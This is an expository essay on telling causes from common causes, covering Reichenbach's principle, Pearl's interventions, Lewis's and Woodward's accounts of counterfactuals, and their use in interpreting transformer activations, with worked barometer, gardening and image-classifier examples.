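# Using interventions to tell causes from common causes, and how this is done inside neural networks

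## Why an association does not reveal its cause

Causal inference is the study of what follows from changing things, such as whether a drug lowers blood pressure or a training course gets people into work. An association between two things does not show that one causes the other, because both may be effects of a third. The most dependable way to find out is to intervene, which means changing the suspected cause from outside and watching the suspected effect. Machine learning researchers now do this inside neural networks to find out which internal parts produce a given behaviour, and the problem of common causes takes an unusual form there.

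### Associations and the causes behind them

A variable is anything that can take more than one value, such as the air pressure over a town or a number inside a computer program. Two variables are associated when knowing the value of one changes the probabilities for the other. Two events A and B are associated when P(A and B), the probability that both happen, differs from P(A) × P(B). Association is symmetric, so if storms are more probable when the barometer reads low, then low readings are more probable, by the same factor, when there is a storm.

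Causation has a direction. A variable X is a cause of Y if changing X from outside, without affecting Y by another route, would change Y or at least its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* surveys this view.

A causal graph represents causal relations as arrows, which cannot form a cycle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses the example of a gas grill. Arrows run from the gas knob to the gas level, from the gas level to the flame, and from the flame to the meat. The flame is a mediator, a variable on a causal path from a cause to an outcome, because turning the knob cooks the meat only through the flame. An arrow stands for a direct cause, but "direct" depends on which variables the graph includes. If the graph left out the gas level, the arrow would run straight from the knob to the flame.

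A common cause is a variable that causes two others, which are therefore associated even if neither causes the other. If one of them is a candidate cause and the other is the outcome of interest, the common cause is a confounder, and it distorts the estimate of the candidate's effect. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, give the example of a job-training programme. People with more schooling or stronger motivation are more likely to enrol, and also more likely to find work whether they enrol or not. A plain comparison of participants with everyone else will therefore overstate the programme's effect.

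Overlooking a common cause is a worse mistake than overlooking a mediator. The philosopher David Papineau illustrates this with anxiety and high blood pressure in *Causal inference and the metaphysics of causation* (2025). If anxiety raises blood pressure through some bodily process that nobody measured, the conclusion that anxiety raises blood pressure is incomplete but still true. If social class affects both and neither affects the other, that conclusion is false, even though a study could find the same figures in either case.

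Hans Reichenbach, a philosopher of science, put the link between association and causation into a general principle in a book that appeared in 1956, after his death. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* (2020) states it, if A and B occur together more often than chance would have it, then A causes B, or B causes A, or some earlier event C causes both. In the last case C has to meet four conditions, in which the upright bar means "given":

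- P(A and B | C) = P(A | C) × P(B | C)
- P(A and B | not C) = P(A | not C) × P(B | not C)
- P(A | C) > P(A | not C)
- P(B | C) > P(B | not C)

The first two conditions mean that C "screens off" A from B, which is to say that once we know whether C happened, A gives no further information about B. The four conditions together entail that A and B are associated, which is why the common cause counts as explaining the association.

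The principle narrows the possibilities to three but does not determine which is correct. It also has exceptions, several of which Papineau lists. The sea level at Venice and the price of bread in London have both risen since 1800, so they are associated, but hardly anyone would look for a causal link. Selection can also create an association. Among people who all have the same high blood pressure, the anxious ones will tend to weigh less, even if anxiety and weight are unrelated in the general population. This is because someone who was neither anxious nor heavy would probably not have had such high blood pressure. Anyone who collects only the cases in which a particular outcome occurred can be misled in this way.

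### Seeing a low reading and setting one

Air pressure is the stock example of a common cause. A fall in pressure lowers a barometer's reading and also brings storms, but the barometer has no influence on the weather. The following numbers are invented. Pressure is low on a given day with probability 0.3. The barometer reads low with probability 0.95 when pressure is low and 0.05 otherwise. A storm comes with probability 0.8 when pressure is low and 0.1 otherwise, whatever the barometer reads.

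The first two rows below show the counts these probabilities give over 10,000 days. In the last two rows, somebody tosses a coin each morning to decide whether to fix the needle by hand at "low" or "high".

| Needle | Days with low pressure | Other days | Storms | Share of days with a storm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads low by itself | 2,850 | 350 | 2,315 | 0.72 |
| Reads high by itself | 150 | 6,650 | 785 | 0.12 |
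| Fixed at low by hand | 1,500 | 3,500 | 1,550 | 0.31 |
| Fixed at high by hand | 1,500 | 3,500 | 1,550 | 0.31 |

When someone only watches the barometer, a storm is six times as likely after a low reading as after a high one. This association helps with forecasting storms, but it is useless for changing the weather. If someone sets the needle by hand, the chance of a storm is 0.31 whether they set it low or high, the same as the overall frequency of storms.

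The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation that distinguishes seeing a value from setting it. P(Y | X) is the probability of Y given that one sees X, and P(Y | do(X)) is the probability of Y given that one sets X from outside. Here P(storm | low reading) is 0.72 and P(storm | do(low reading)) is 0.31. Both average the probability of a storm when the pressure is low, 0.8, and when it is not, 0.1, but with different weights. Seeing a low reading raises the probability of low pressure from 0.30 to 0.89, so the average is 0.89 × 0.8 + 0.11 × 0.1. Setting the needle cuts the arrow from the pressure to the needle, so the reading is no longer evidence about the pressure and the average is 0.30 × 0.8 + 0.70 × 0.1.

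The coin matters because an experimenter who looked at the sky before choosing where to put the needle would bring the association back, however freely they chose, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. Sometimes setting a variable gives the same probability as observing it. If one could lower the air pressure itself, the chance of a storm would be 0.8, the same as on days when the pressure is low anyway, because nothing in this example causes both the pressure and the storm.

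If someone has recorded the pressure, we can also get the right answer without touching the needle. On low-pressure days the chance of a storm is 0.8 whether the barometer reads low or, on the few days when it errs, high. On other days the chance is 0.1 for either reading. Among days with the same kind of pressure, then, the reading makes no difference to the chance of a storm. Statisticians call this kind of comparison adjusting for the confounder, and much of causal inference from surveys and medical records consists of it. Here it requires a record of the pressure and some days on which the barometer errs.

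### Different causes, identical data

It is tempting to think that a large enough body of observations would settle the matter by itself. James Woodward, a philosopher of science, shows why it need not, with two systems of equations in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The measured variables are X, Y and Z. The letters U and V stand for all the influences that nobody measured. In the first system, X affects Y, and both affect Z:

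Y = aX + U
Z = bX + cY + V

Now substitute the first equation into the second. The result is Z = (b + ac)X + (cU + V), which one can write more shortly as a second system:

Y = aX + U
Z = dX + W, with d = b + ac and W = cU + V

By algebra, the two systems must agree on every observed combination of X, Y and Z. But they conflict as causal accounts, because Y is a cause of Z in the first and has no effect on Z in the second.

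For example, let a = 2, b = 1 and c = 3, so that d = 7. In a case with X = 1, U = 1 and V = 0, Y is 3. The first system gives Z = 1 + 9 + 0 = 10, and the second gives Z = 7 + 3 = 10. If we then set Y to 0 from outside and leave X, U and V unchanged, Z falls to 1 in the first system but stays at 10 in the second. This experiment on Y distinguishes the two systems, which more passive observations would not do, however many we made.

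In the second system, the unmeasured term W contains U, which also affects Y, so U is a hidden common cause of Y and Z. A researcher who could rule out hidden common causes could therefore reject this system without an experiment, but in practice it is often unclear whether there are any.

### The parts of a transformer

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long calculation, which produces many intermediate numbers and runs in stages called layers. The numbers that a part of the network computes on a given input are that part's activations. Nearly all current language models use a design called the transformer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes this design in a survey of methods for studying the internals of such networks.

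The input to a language model is a text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and from then on keeps one running vector for each position in the text. This running sum is the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds something to it. Leaving aside a rescaling step, the stream after layer ℓ is

h(ℓ) = h(0) + the sum, over layers 1 to ℓ, of [attention output + MLP output]

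where h(0) is the vector that the token started with.

An attention head moves information between positions. At each position, it assigns weights to the tokens it can draw on and adds a weighted mixture of information from them to the stream. A layer has many heads in parallel. The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layer comes after the heads and processes each position separately. It spreads the vector over a larger set of units called neurons, applies a simple nonlinear function to each, and adds the result back to the stream. Heads, MLP layers and single neurons are all components, meaning parts on which one can intervene.

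After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into logits, one score for each token in its vocabulary. A token's probability of coming next is proportional to the exponential of its logit, so a token whose logit is 2 higher than another's is e², or about 7.4, times as probable. The model picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

### Why a fully known network poses the same problem

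Anyone who has the weights of a network can record every activation and repeat every multiplication. Doctors and economists never have such complete access to the systems they study. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) describes a small network as a causal model in which the input is the only external variable and fully determines every activation and the output. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) likewise treats a network as a complete causal graph from input to output, with the components as mediators.

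Even so, one can follow every operation in such a model and still be unable to explain, in terms a person can use, why it behaves as it does. The Stanford AI Lab calls this something of a paradox. It arises partly because the graph has too many arrows. Each component adds to a stream that every later layer reads, so nearly every component has some route to the output. We can't infer much from a route's existence about how much it contributes to the output on a particular task.

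As with the barometer, the remaining problem is a common cause. The input causes every activation and also the output, so an activation can track the output closely without contributing to it. For example, favourable film reviews contain words of praise, which will affect many neurons in a model that judges whether reviews are favourable. Some of these neurons may contribute to the verdict, while others may serve a different purpose, such as predicting the reviewer's next adjective, and still rise and fall with the verdict. Because the residual stream carries forward what earlier layers have added, information about the praise can also remain readable in places where no later component uses it.

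Within a single pass through the network, the output cannot cause an earlier activation, because calculation runs forward. (It can affect activations in later passes, because each new token becomes part of the next input.) Within one pass, then, only two of Reichenbach's three possibilities remain: the activation causes the output, or a common cause affects both.

The common cause can be in an earlier layer of the network rather than in the input itself. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) considers a model that refuses some requests and complies with others. Suppose that the activations at some layer predict very accurately whether the model will refuse, so that P(refusal | activation) differs from P(refusal). The prediction would be just as accurate if an earlier layer had encoded something else about the request that affects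 both the activations and the refusal. The accuracy therefore shows that refusal can be read off this layer, but not whether the model relies on that information.

Researchers often do such reading with a probe, a small classifier trained on a network's activations, and it is easy to assume without noticing that the network uses whatever the probe can read. Latent reasoning models carry out intermediate steps of reasoning in their activations instead of in words. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) finds that researchers studying these models often make this assumption, basing claims about the reasoning on readouts alone. *The Weight of Silence* (2026), a study of a chess-playing latent reasoning model, calls for evidence that changing the internal quantity, and nothing else, changes the output in the way the claim predicts.

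Adjusting for a confounder means comparing cases in which the confounder is the same and the candidate cause differs. Such cases exist for a barometer because its errors can produce different readings at the same air pressure. They do not exist for a neural network, even though its input is known, because fixing the input also fixes every activation. Reichenbach's screening-off test fails for the same reason. Given the input, an activation adds no information about the output, whether or not it contributes to the output.

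Fotouhi, Bahadori and colleagues (2024) faced this problem in *Removing Spurious Correlation from Neural Network Interpretations*, when they looked for the MLP layers behind toxic replies in two small language models, Bloomz and Phi-3-mini. They adjusted for the topic of the conversation, which is coarser than the full input, and compressed their descriptions of the prompts and activations so that different prompts would overlap. Across three topics, the share of toxic replies from Bloomz ranged from 6.6 to 8.7 per cent. After the adjustment for topic, responsibility for toxicity looked less concentrated in a few MLP layers, most clearly in Bloomz. The experiments are preliminary, because the estimates come from reweighting recorded runs and the researchers left switching off the identified layers to future work. But the study shows that a confounder such as topic can change which parts of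 a network seem responsible.

In a neural network, though, one can set any activation to any value. An invented example, much smaller than any real network, shows why this is useful. Two neurons, A and B, both take the value 1 on a favourable review and −1 on an unfavourable one. The output is a score, and a positive score means "favourable". The three networks below differ only in how they use the two neurons.

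| How the network computes its score | Score on a favourable review | Score on the same review with B set to −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × A | 2 | 2 |
| A + B | 2 | 0 |
| 2 × B | 2 | −2 |

On every review, the three networks give identical scores and activations, and in all three B predicts the verdict perfectly. Recordings therefore cannot tell the networks apart, just as they could not tell Woodward's two systems apart, but setting B once can. These networks involve so little arithmetic that one could also read B's effect from the formula. In a transformer, however, B may affect the logits through dozens of later heads and MLP layers whose outputs depend on one another nonlinearly, so the practical way to learn how much B contributes is to set it and run the rest of the network.

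## What an intervention changes and what it holds fixed

To find out what neuron B contributes, a researcher takes a review that makes B 1 and asks what the score would have been if B had been −1. A statement about what would have happened if something had been different is called a counterfactual. We judge it by comparing the actual situation with one that is the same except for that change.

The meaning of "the same" is unclear here. Suppose that a barometer read low this morning because the pressure was low, and that a storm followed. If the barometer had read high, the pressure might have been high too, and there would have been no storm. Or the pressure might still have been low and the barometer faulty, and the storm would have come anyway. Something besides the reading is different in both cases, so an account of intervention has to specify what else changes.

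### The closest possible world

David Lewis's *Causation* (1973) defines when a counterfactual is true using possible worlds, which are complete ways that things might have been. One world is closer to ours than another if it resembles ours more overall. The counterfactual "if A were true, C would be true" is true if some world with both A and C is closer to ours than any world with A but without C. Roughly, this means that C is true in the closest worlds where A is true. If A is true in no possible world, the counterfactual also counts as true.

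Suppose two events, c and e, both happened. For Lewis, e depends causally on c if e would not have happened without c, and c is a cause of e if a chain of such dependences leads from c to e. Whether e would have happened without c depends on which possible worlds without c count as closest to the actual one.

The philosopher Kit Fine saw a difficulty here. In his example, President Nixon had a button wired to launch a nuclear attack and never pressed it. It seems true that if he had pressed it, there would have been a nuclear war. But a world in which he presses it and the signal fails looks much more like ours than one with a nuclear war. Lewis (1979) replied in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow* that we should start from counterfactuals we know to be true and work out what kind of resemblance would make them so, rather than start from offhand judgements of resemblance.

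David Lewis assumed that the laws of nature are deterministic, so two worlds that perfectly obey the same laws are exactly alike always or never. He then compared four kinds of world in which Nixon presses the button.

| What happens | Violations of our laws | Exact match with our history |
|---|---|---|
| A few extra neurons fire in Nixon's brain, he presses the button, and war follows | One small one | Until just before he presses |
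| He presses the button and no law ever fails | None | None, even in the remote past |
| Neurons misfire, he presses the button, and the signal vanishes on its way to the rockets | Two small ones | Until just before he presses, and only a rough match afterwards |
| Neurons misfire, he presses the button, and then the signal, his fingerprint, his memory and every other trace vanish | One small and one very large | Everywhere except for a short interval |

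The world with the war has to come out closest. It does so if we rank the respects of resemblance in this order:

1. Avoid large, widespread and varied violations of law.
2. Make the region of space and time that matches our world exactly as large as possible.
3. Avoid even small, local violations of law.
4. Give little or no weight to approximate similarity, even in matters that we care about greatly.

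There would be no exact match without some violation of law, so a small violation in one place is worth making to keep the past as it was. Stopping the signal as well would require another violation and gain only an approximate match, which counts for little. Erasing every trace would restore an exact match, but would require an enormous violation.

### Why the inference from the barometer to the storm fails

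A backtracking counterfactual is a claim that the past would have been different if the present were different. Lewis gives an example of how easily we reason this way. Jim and Jack quarrelled yesterday, and Jack is still furious, so if Jim asked him for help today, Jack would refuse. But Jim is proud and would never ask after a quarrel, so if he asked today, there would have to have been no quarrel yesterday, and Jack would help. Lewis accepts that either answer can be right in a suitable conversation, but he holds that we ordinarily keep the past fixed and that only this ordinary reading is relevant to causation.

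On the stormy morning, somebody might argue that the reading caused the storm:

1. If the barometer had not read low, the pressure would not have been low.
2. If the pressure had not been low, there would have been no storm.
3. Therefore, if the barometer had not read low, there would have been no storm.

Lewis denies the first step, which backtracks from an effect to its cause. To remove the low reading, we can leave the history of the weather unchanged until just before the needle moves, and then suppose that the needle sticks. This requires one small violation of law. Changing the weather instead would mean departing from actual history earlier and over a larger area, with no benefit. In the closest world, then, the pressure is low and the barometer is faulty. The second step is still true, but it concerns a world in which the pressure is not low, so it does not apply. The third statement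 is false because the storm still comes.

The barometer's reading does depend on the pressure, since a working barometer would have read higher if the pressure had been higher. Lewis attributes this one-way dependence to the barometer being more localised and delicate than the weather, so that a slight departure from what actually happened is enough to upset it.

The simpler rule that causes must come before their effects would not block the argument, because the low reading comes before the storm. Lewis also objects that the rule would exclude backward causation by definition and make it trivial to explain the direction of time through the direction of causation.

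His own solution faces a different objection. If the barometer would have been faulty had it not read low, then whether it is in working order seems to depend on its reading, and so to be an effect of it. *Counterfactual Analyses of Causation*, a paper on effects and their common causes, endorses the philosopher Helen Beebee's reply that being in working order is a standing disposition to respond to the pressure, while Lewis's analysis applies only to events.

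### Replacing one equation

Judea Pearl's version needs no comparison of worlds. Pearl (2013), in *Structural counterfactuals*, starts from a model in which each variable has an equation that determines it from other variables and from background conditions. To find out what Y would have been if X had been x, we delete the equation for X, write X = x in its place, keep every other equation and solve for Y. The procedure has three steps:

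1. Abduction: use what actually happened to work out the background conditions.
2. Action: replace the equation for X.
3. Prediction: solve the altered set of equations.

For example, take these invented equations, with pressure in millibars and wind in knots. A is the state of the atmosphere, E is the error of the barometer, and V stands for everything else that affects the wind:

Pressure = A
Reading = Pressure + E
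Wind = (1,010 − Pressure) + V

On one day the pressure is 980, the reading is 982 and the wind is 35. From these values we infer that A = 980, E = 2 and V = 5. The rows below show what follows from different suppositions about that day.

| Supposition | Pressure | Reading | Wind |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (what actually happened) | 980 | 982 | 35 |
| "Reading = 1,010" replaces the equation for the reading | 980 | 1,010 | 35 |
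| "Pressure = 1,000" replaces the equation for the pressure | 1,000 | 1,002 | 15 |
| The reading is 1,010, all the equations stay, and we revise A to fit | 1,008 | 1,010 | 7 |

The last row is the backtracking answer, which we get by keeping the equation that connects the reading to the pressure, so that a different reading is evidence of a different pressure. If we replace that equation, the reading is no longer evidence about the pressure, and the wind stays as it was.

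The abduction step makes the answer apply to a particular day. In the earlier barometer example, the chance of a storm was 0.31 wherever somebody set the needle. But if we know there was a storm on a given day, we can conclude that it would have come wherever the needle had been, because the pressure and everything else that contributed to the storm would have been the same.

Pearl applies the same distinction to two sentences about Kennedy's assassination. Most people accept "if Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did" but reject "if Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have". To judge the first, we add the information that Oswald didn't do it to what we already know, including that somebody killed Kennedy. To judge the second, we change only Oswald's action in the model and leave open whether Kennedy dies.

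Pearl regards his "mini-surgeries" on equations as replacing Lewis's miracles. In the Nixon example, we set the button to "pressed" and leave the equations for the wiring and the rockets unchanged, so the war follows. Disconnecting the button as well would be a further change that the supposition does not require.

A researcher can carry out this procedure literally on a neural network. The input and weights are known, so there are no background conditions to infer. The researcher overwrites one activation and lets the network compute everything downstream as usual.

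### Four conditions on an intervention

Deleting an equation on paper is easy, but an experimenter has to do something in the world that amounts to the same thing. James Woodward's four conditions, which he sets out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describe what this requires. Here I is the intervention, X is the variable that it changes, and Y is the outcome:

- M1: I is the only cause of X, so the usual causes of X no longer affect it.
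- M2: I does not cause Y by a route that bypasses X.
- M3: I is not itself an effect of anything that causes Y by a route that bypasses X.
- M4: I leaves all other causes of Y as they were, except those on the path from I through X to Y.

When the experimenter looks at the pressure and sets the needle to match, M1 holds because the experimenter's hand alone determines the reading, and M2 holds because moving the needle does not affect the weather. But M3 fails, because the pressure causes the experimenter's choice and also causes storms independently of the needle. The needle and the storms therefore stay associated, which they would not if a coin flip determined the setting.

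M1 would fail if the experimenter only rested a finger lightly on the needle, because the pressure would still move the needle a little and so partly determine the reading.

A drug that works only as a placebo shows why we need M2. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a coin toss divides 200 patients into two equal groups, and that 60 recover in the group given the drug, compared with 40 in the group given nothing. M1 and M3 hold, because only the coin determines who takes the drug. But being given a pill also raises patients' hopes, and suppose these alone account for the extra 20 recoveries. The intervention then affects recovery by a route that bypasses the drug's chemistry, which violates M2. It also violates M4, because it changes the patients' hopes, which are another cause of recovery. If the comparison group gets a dummy pill instead, 60 patients recover in each group, because hope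 helps both groups equally and the drug itself adds nothing.

None of the conditions requires a human being. The philosophers Peter Menzies and Huw Price had proposed that A causes B if bringing about A would be an effective way for a free agent to bring about B. Woodward objects that the experimenter who looks at the pressure and the one who hands out the placebo may both be acting freely. Whether a change in X counts as an intervention depends on where the change comes from and what else it affects. A purely natural event can therefore count as an intervention, and scientists call such an event a natural experiment.

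Woodward measures the effect of X on Y as the difference in Y between two interventions on X in the same background circumstances. In the weather example, raising the pressure from 980 to 1,000 lowers the wind by 20 knots. Pearl's formula gives the wind when the pressure is set to 1,000, which is 15 knots, including 5 from V. V cancels out of the difference here because the equation adds it. If the equation multiplied the pressure by V, the effect of the pressure would depend on V, and we would have to specify V to state the effect.

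### Where the accounts disagree

The three accounts agree about the barometer but disagree about counterfactuals whose "if" clause is actually true. Suppose a machine outputs 3 only when its dial is at 1.5, and the dial is in fact at 1.5. Would the output be 3 if the dial were somewhere between 1 and 3? By Lewis's rule it would, because the closest world to the actual world is the actual world itself, where the dial is between 1 and 3 and the output is 3. Woodward takes the question to be about every intervention that puts the dial in that range, and he answers no because most of them would not produce a 3. His reading is more useful for controlling the machine, because someone who relied on Lewis's answer might turn the dial to 2 expecting a 3.

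The accounts also treat impossible suppositions differently. Lewis's rule makes every counterfactual with an impossible supposition true, so "if 7 had been an even number, the bridge would have collapsed" and "if 7 had been an even number, the bridge would have stood" are both true. A causal claim that rested on such a counterfactual could never be false. Woodward wants to use counterfactuals to test causal claims, so he does not want any counterfactual to be true automatically.

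A third disagreement concerns a cause that acts both directly and through several intermediates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causation and Manipulability* describes the case with letters standing for the events. As an illustration, suppose a general radios a regiment an order to advance, which is enough to make it advance, and also sends twenty messengers with the same order. The disagreement is over whether the regiment would have failed to advance if none of the messengers had set out.

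This counterfactual seems false, because the radio order would still have arrived. Equation replacement gives this answer, since we set each of the twenty messengers to "did not set out" and leave the general's order unchanged. Under what Woodward takes to be the natural extension of Lewis's theory, however, we compare two worlds. In one, the general gives the order and twenty separate violations of law stop the twenty messengers. In the other, a single violation stops the general from giving the order, so no messenger sets out and the regiment stays where it is. The second world matches ours for slightly less time, but it needs only one violation. With enough messengers, it counts as closer to ours, and the counterfactual counts as true.

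The disagreement matters for experiments on networks. A researcher who switches off twenty components wants to know what the rest of the network does when its earlier activations stay the same. Knowing that a different input could have switched off all twenty with fewer changes wouldn't help.

### Is the definition circular?

Each of Woodward's conditions, M1 to M4, uses the idea of a cause. Critics therefore object that his account is circular, because it explains causation using interventions and interventions using causation. Someone who did not already understand what a cause is could not learn it from these conditions.

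Woodward concedes that he has not reduced causation to anything else, but he denies that his definition is viciously circular. To find out whether a drug causes recovery, we need to know some causal facts, such as how the patients came to take it and whether the act of giving it helps them in other ways, but we don't need to know whether the drug itself works. Pearl's definition is more vulnerable to the charge of circularity because it requires an intervention to leave every other mechanism intact, which seems to include any mechanism leading from the drug to recovery.

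Woodward adds that a circular account can still have content, because it can conflict with other accounts. If a gardener fails to water a plant and it dies, Woodward's account counts the failure as a cause of the death, because an intervention on the watering would have saved the plant. Theories that require a cause to pass energy or some other conserved quantity to its effect do not count the failure as a cause.

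In *Taking Control*, a doctoral thesis on theories of this kind, Strandin (2020) argues that the circle is vicious after all, and that Woodward's theory cannot explain what causation is or what causal claims mean. But Strandin accepts a sufficient condition for causation that the theory implies, and this part of the theory can justify rules for drawing causal conclusions from experiments, which is all an experimenter needs. The circularity still matters in practice because every experiment relies on some causal assumptions about the intervention itself, and if these are wrong, the conclusion may be wrong too.

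### Causes that nobody can manipulate

Friction between continental plates caused the 1989 San Francisco earthquake, although nobody could have moved the plates. Menzies and Price replied that we can manipulate similar situations, such as the models seismologists use to simulate the movement of plates. But a small model may leave out processes that become important at full size. To know that the model is similar in the right way, we have to know that the same causes are at work in it, but Menzies and Price had hoped to define causes without presupposing any.

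Woodward's conditions do not depend on what people are able to do, but the moon's effect on the tides still poses a problem for them. Anything massive enough to shift the moon might also pull on the oceans directly, which would violate M2. There may be no physical process that could change the moon's pull and nothing else. Woodward answers that we can still use Newton's theory to work out what the tides would be if only the moon's pull were different. He counts an intervention as "possible" if we can describe it coherently and have a well-supported theory from which to calculate its result.

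The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock with a reason to require that interventions be possible, even though Pearl can simply set the moon's pull to a new value in an equation. We can rearrange an equation that links the moon's pull to the tides so that it gives the pull as a function of the tides. If causation were only a matter of inserting numbers and calculating, the tides would then cause the moon's pull. We can tell that they don't because no possible intervention on the tides would change the moon's pull.

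The requirement also affects what counts as causation in physics. A conservation law relates the spins of two entangled particles, so going by calculation alone, each spin would seem to depend causally on the other. Physicists commonly take certain theorems to show that nobody could use one spin to control the other, so on the stricter view neither spin causes the other.

Woodward's approach may not apply when the supposed cause is the state of the entire universe. Pearl thinks it doesn't, because nothing would be left outside the universe to intervene on it, but other philosophers disagree.

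### Does the ranking give the right direction?

Lewis's ranking makes no distinction between earlier and later. He thought the direction of dependence came from the many traces that events leave in our world. A small miracle is enough to make a world depart from our history, but bringing it back into exact agreement would take a huge one, because every trace would have to be changed separately.

Elga, in *Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence*, argues that this is wrong. Gretta cracks an egg into a hot pan at 8:00, and by 8:05 it has cooked. If we ran this history in reverse, heat and vibrations would converge on the egg, which would uncook itself and leap back into its shell. This takes extremely precise coordination among a vast number of molecules. If we shift a few molecules in the pan at 8:05 and then calculate backwards, that coordination is lost. The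 egg stays in the pan, and as we go further back, it cools and rots.

In the normal order of time, a puddle of rotten slime in this world gradually turns into what looks like a freshly cooked egg, and Gretta remembers cracking an egg she never cracked. This world is extremely improbable, but it breaks the laws only once, in one small place, and it matches our world exactly from 8:05 onwards. The ranking therefore gives us no reason to prefer the world in which Gretta's past is the same and she puts the egg back in the fridge. Elga points out that many everyday processes, such as milk mixing into coffee, are just as fragile in reverse.

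*Counterfactual Analyses of Causation* gives an example of a common cause. A lead slab hangs from a wire and just touches an iron slab below it, which solder holds in place. Sprung rods connect the lead slab to a third slab, which follows it down after a short delay. When the wire breaks, the lead slab pushes the iron slab down, and then the third slab descends. The lead slab's fall is the common cause of the other two movements, and the iron slab has no effect on the third.

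If the iron slab had not moved, either the lead slab would have passed straight through it, which would take millions of violations of the laws of nature, or the wire would have held, which would take one small violation a moment earlier. By Lewis's ranking, the wire would have held, so the third slab would not have moved either. This makes the third slab's movement depend on the iron slab's, which is the false inference that the ban on backtracking was supposed to block.

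One could repair the ranking by letting even a slight gain in exact match make up for a large violation, provided that the violation is not also widespread and varied. The world in which the lead slab passes through the iron one would then be exactly as close as the world in which the wire holds. The third slab descends in one of these worlds, so its movement would no longer depend on the iron slab's. *Counterfactual Analyses of Causation* rejects this repair for two reasons. First, our reason for denying that the third slab depends on the iron one would be that the lead slab might have passed through solid iron, and hardly anybody reasons like that. Second, we would lose some true causal claims. Suppose that spikes on the iron slab scratch the walls as it descends, and that the lead slab has identical spikes. If the lead slab might have passed through the iron one, it might have made the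 same scratches, so we could no longer say that there would have been no scratches if the iron slab had not descended.

Replacing an equation gives the right answer about the three slabs. If we set the iron slab to "does not move" and keep the equation that connects the third slab to the lead one, the third slab still descends. But in the altered equations, the lead slab descends while the iron slab beneath it stays in place. The method works only if we treat these two movements as separately adjustable, whether or not anything could adjust them separately in practice.

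Lewis considered a rule that holds the past fixed until shortly before the change. He thought it worked well in ordinary cases, but he rejected it as a general account because it leaves no room for time travel and does not apply to suppositions about no particular time, such as "if kangaroos had no tails". *The time-asymmetry of causation* says we must explain both why causes usually precede their effects and why we can act for the sake of the future but not the past. A rule that we choose to adopt explains neither. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), most rival accounts try to explain this asymmetry through statistical mechanics, the nature of agency, or both.

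Pearl's equations do not explain this either, because whoever writes them has already decided which variable each equation determines. That decision needs evidence for a barometer or a drug, but in a neural network it follows from the order of the calculation.

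## Changing candidate causes one at a time

Two candidate causes often go together, and an experimenter then has to find out whether the outcome depends on one of them, on both or on neither. Suppose that a gardener gives some plants extra fertiliser and extra water, and gives the rest neither. Over a summer the favoured plants grow 20 cm and the others 10 cm. At least five causal structures fit these invented figures:

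- The fertiliser makes the difference and the water has no effect.
- The water makes the difference and the fertiliser has no effect.
- Each adds some growth.
- They work only in combination.
- Neither has any effect. The gardener favours the plants in the sunny half of the greenhouse, and the sun makes them grow.

The gardener can find out which structure is right by tossing two coins for each plant, one to decide on fertiliser and one to decide on water. This produces four groups, each with about half its plants in the sun. The table shows the average growth in centimetres that each structure predicts.

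| Structure | Neither | Fertiliser only | Water only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only fertiliser matters | 10 | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| Only water matters | 10 | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Each adds some growth | 10 | 16 | 14 | 20 |
| They work only in combination | 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Only the sun matters | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |

The gardener needs all four groups. For example, if fertiliser and water work only in combination, a gardener without the group that gets both would see no effect from either, just as if only the sun mattered.

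### Telling a chain from a common cause

One candidate cause may also affect the other. People who sleep badly tend to be stressed and to have headaches. Poor sleep may cause stress, which may then cause headaches (a causal chain), or stress may be a common cause of poor sleep and headaches. In both structures, poor sleep is associated with headaches, but not among people who are equally stressed. Reichenbach's screening-off test therefore can't tell the two structures apart, but an experiment that changes how well people sleep can.

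| Experiment | If sleep affects stress and stress affects headaches | If stress affects both sleep and headaches |
|---|---|---|
| Improve sleep and let stress respond | Fewer headaches | No change in headaches |
| Improve sleep and hold stress fixed | No change in headaches | No change in headaches |
| Reduce stress and hold sleep fixed | Fewer headaches | Fewer headaches |

Improving sleep while holding stress fixed shows whether sleep affects headaches by some route other than stress, but it doesn't distinguish the two structures. Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, call X a direct cause of Y if some intervention on X would change Y while all other variables in the system stay fixed. In the chain, sleep causes headaches only indirectly, through stress, so an experimenter who always held stress fixed would wrongly conclude that sleep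 doesn't affect headaches.

Holding stress fixed means setting it from outside, which is different from selecting people who happen to be equally stressed. Suppose the chain is correct and long hours at a screen also cause both stress and headaches. Among equally stressed people, those who sleep well will tend to spend longer at a screen, through the same selection effect that linked anxiety to lower weight. They will have more headaches as a result, so good sleep will appear to cause headaches.

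### A cow on a beach

Image classifiers raise the same problem, because most photographs of cows also show grass. Suppose that a classifier gives the label "cow" to these shares of the images in four groups:

| | Grass | Beach |
|---|---|---|
| Cow | 0.96 | 0.40 |
| No cow | 0.60 | 0.04 |

A researcher whose photographs all show either a cow on grass or an empty beach sees only the rates 0.96 and 0.04. The researcher can't attribute all of the 0.92 difference to the cow, because the difference would be the same if the label depended entirely on the grass.

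Testing all four combinations, which statisticians call crossing the factors, separates the two effects. Adding a cow raises the rate by 0.96 − 0.60 = 0.36 on grass and by 0.40 − 0.04 = 0.36 on a beach. Changing the background from beach to grass raises it by 0.56, with or without a cow. The two effects add up to 0.92, and the grass accounts for more of it than the cow.

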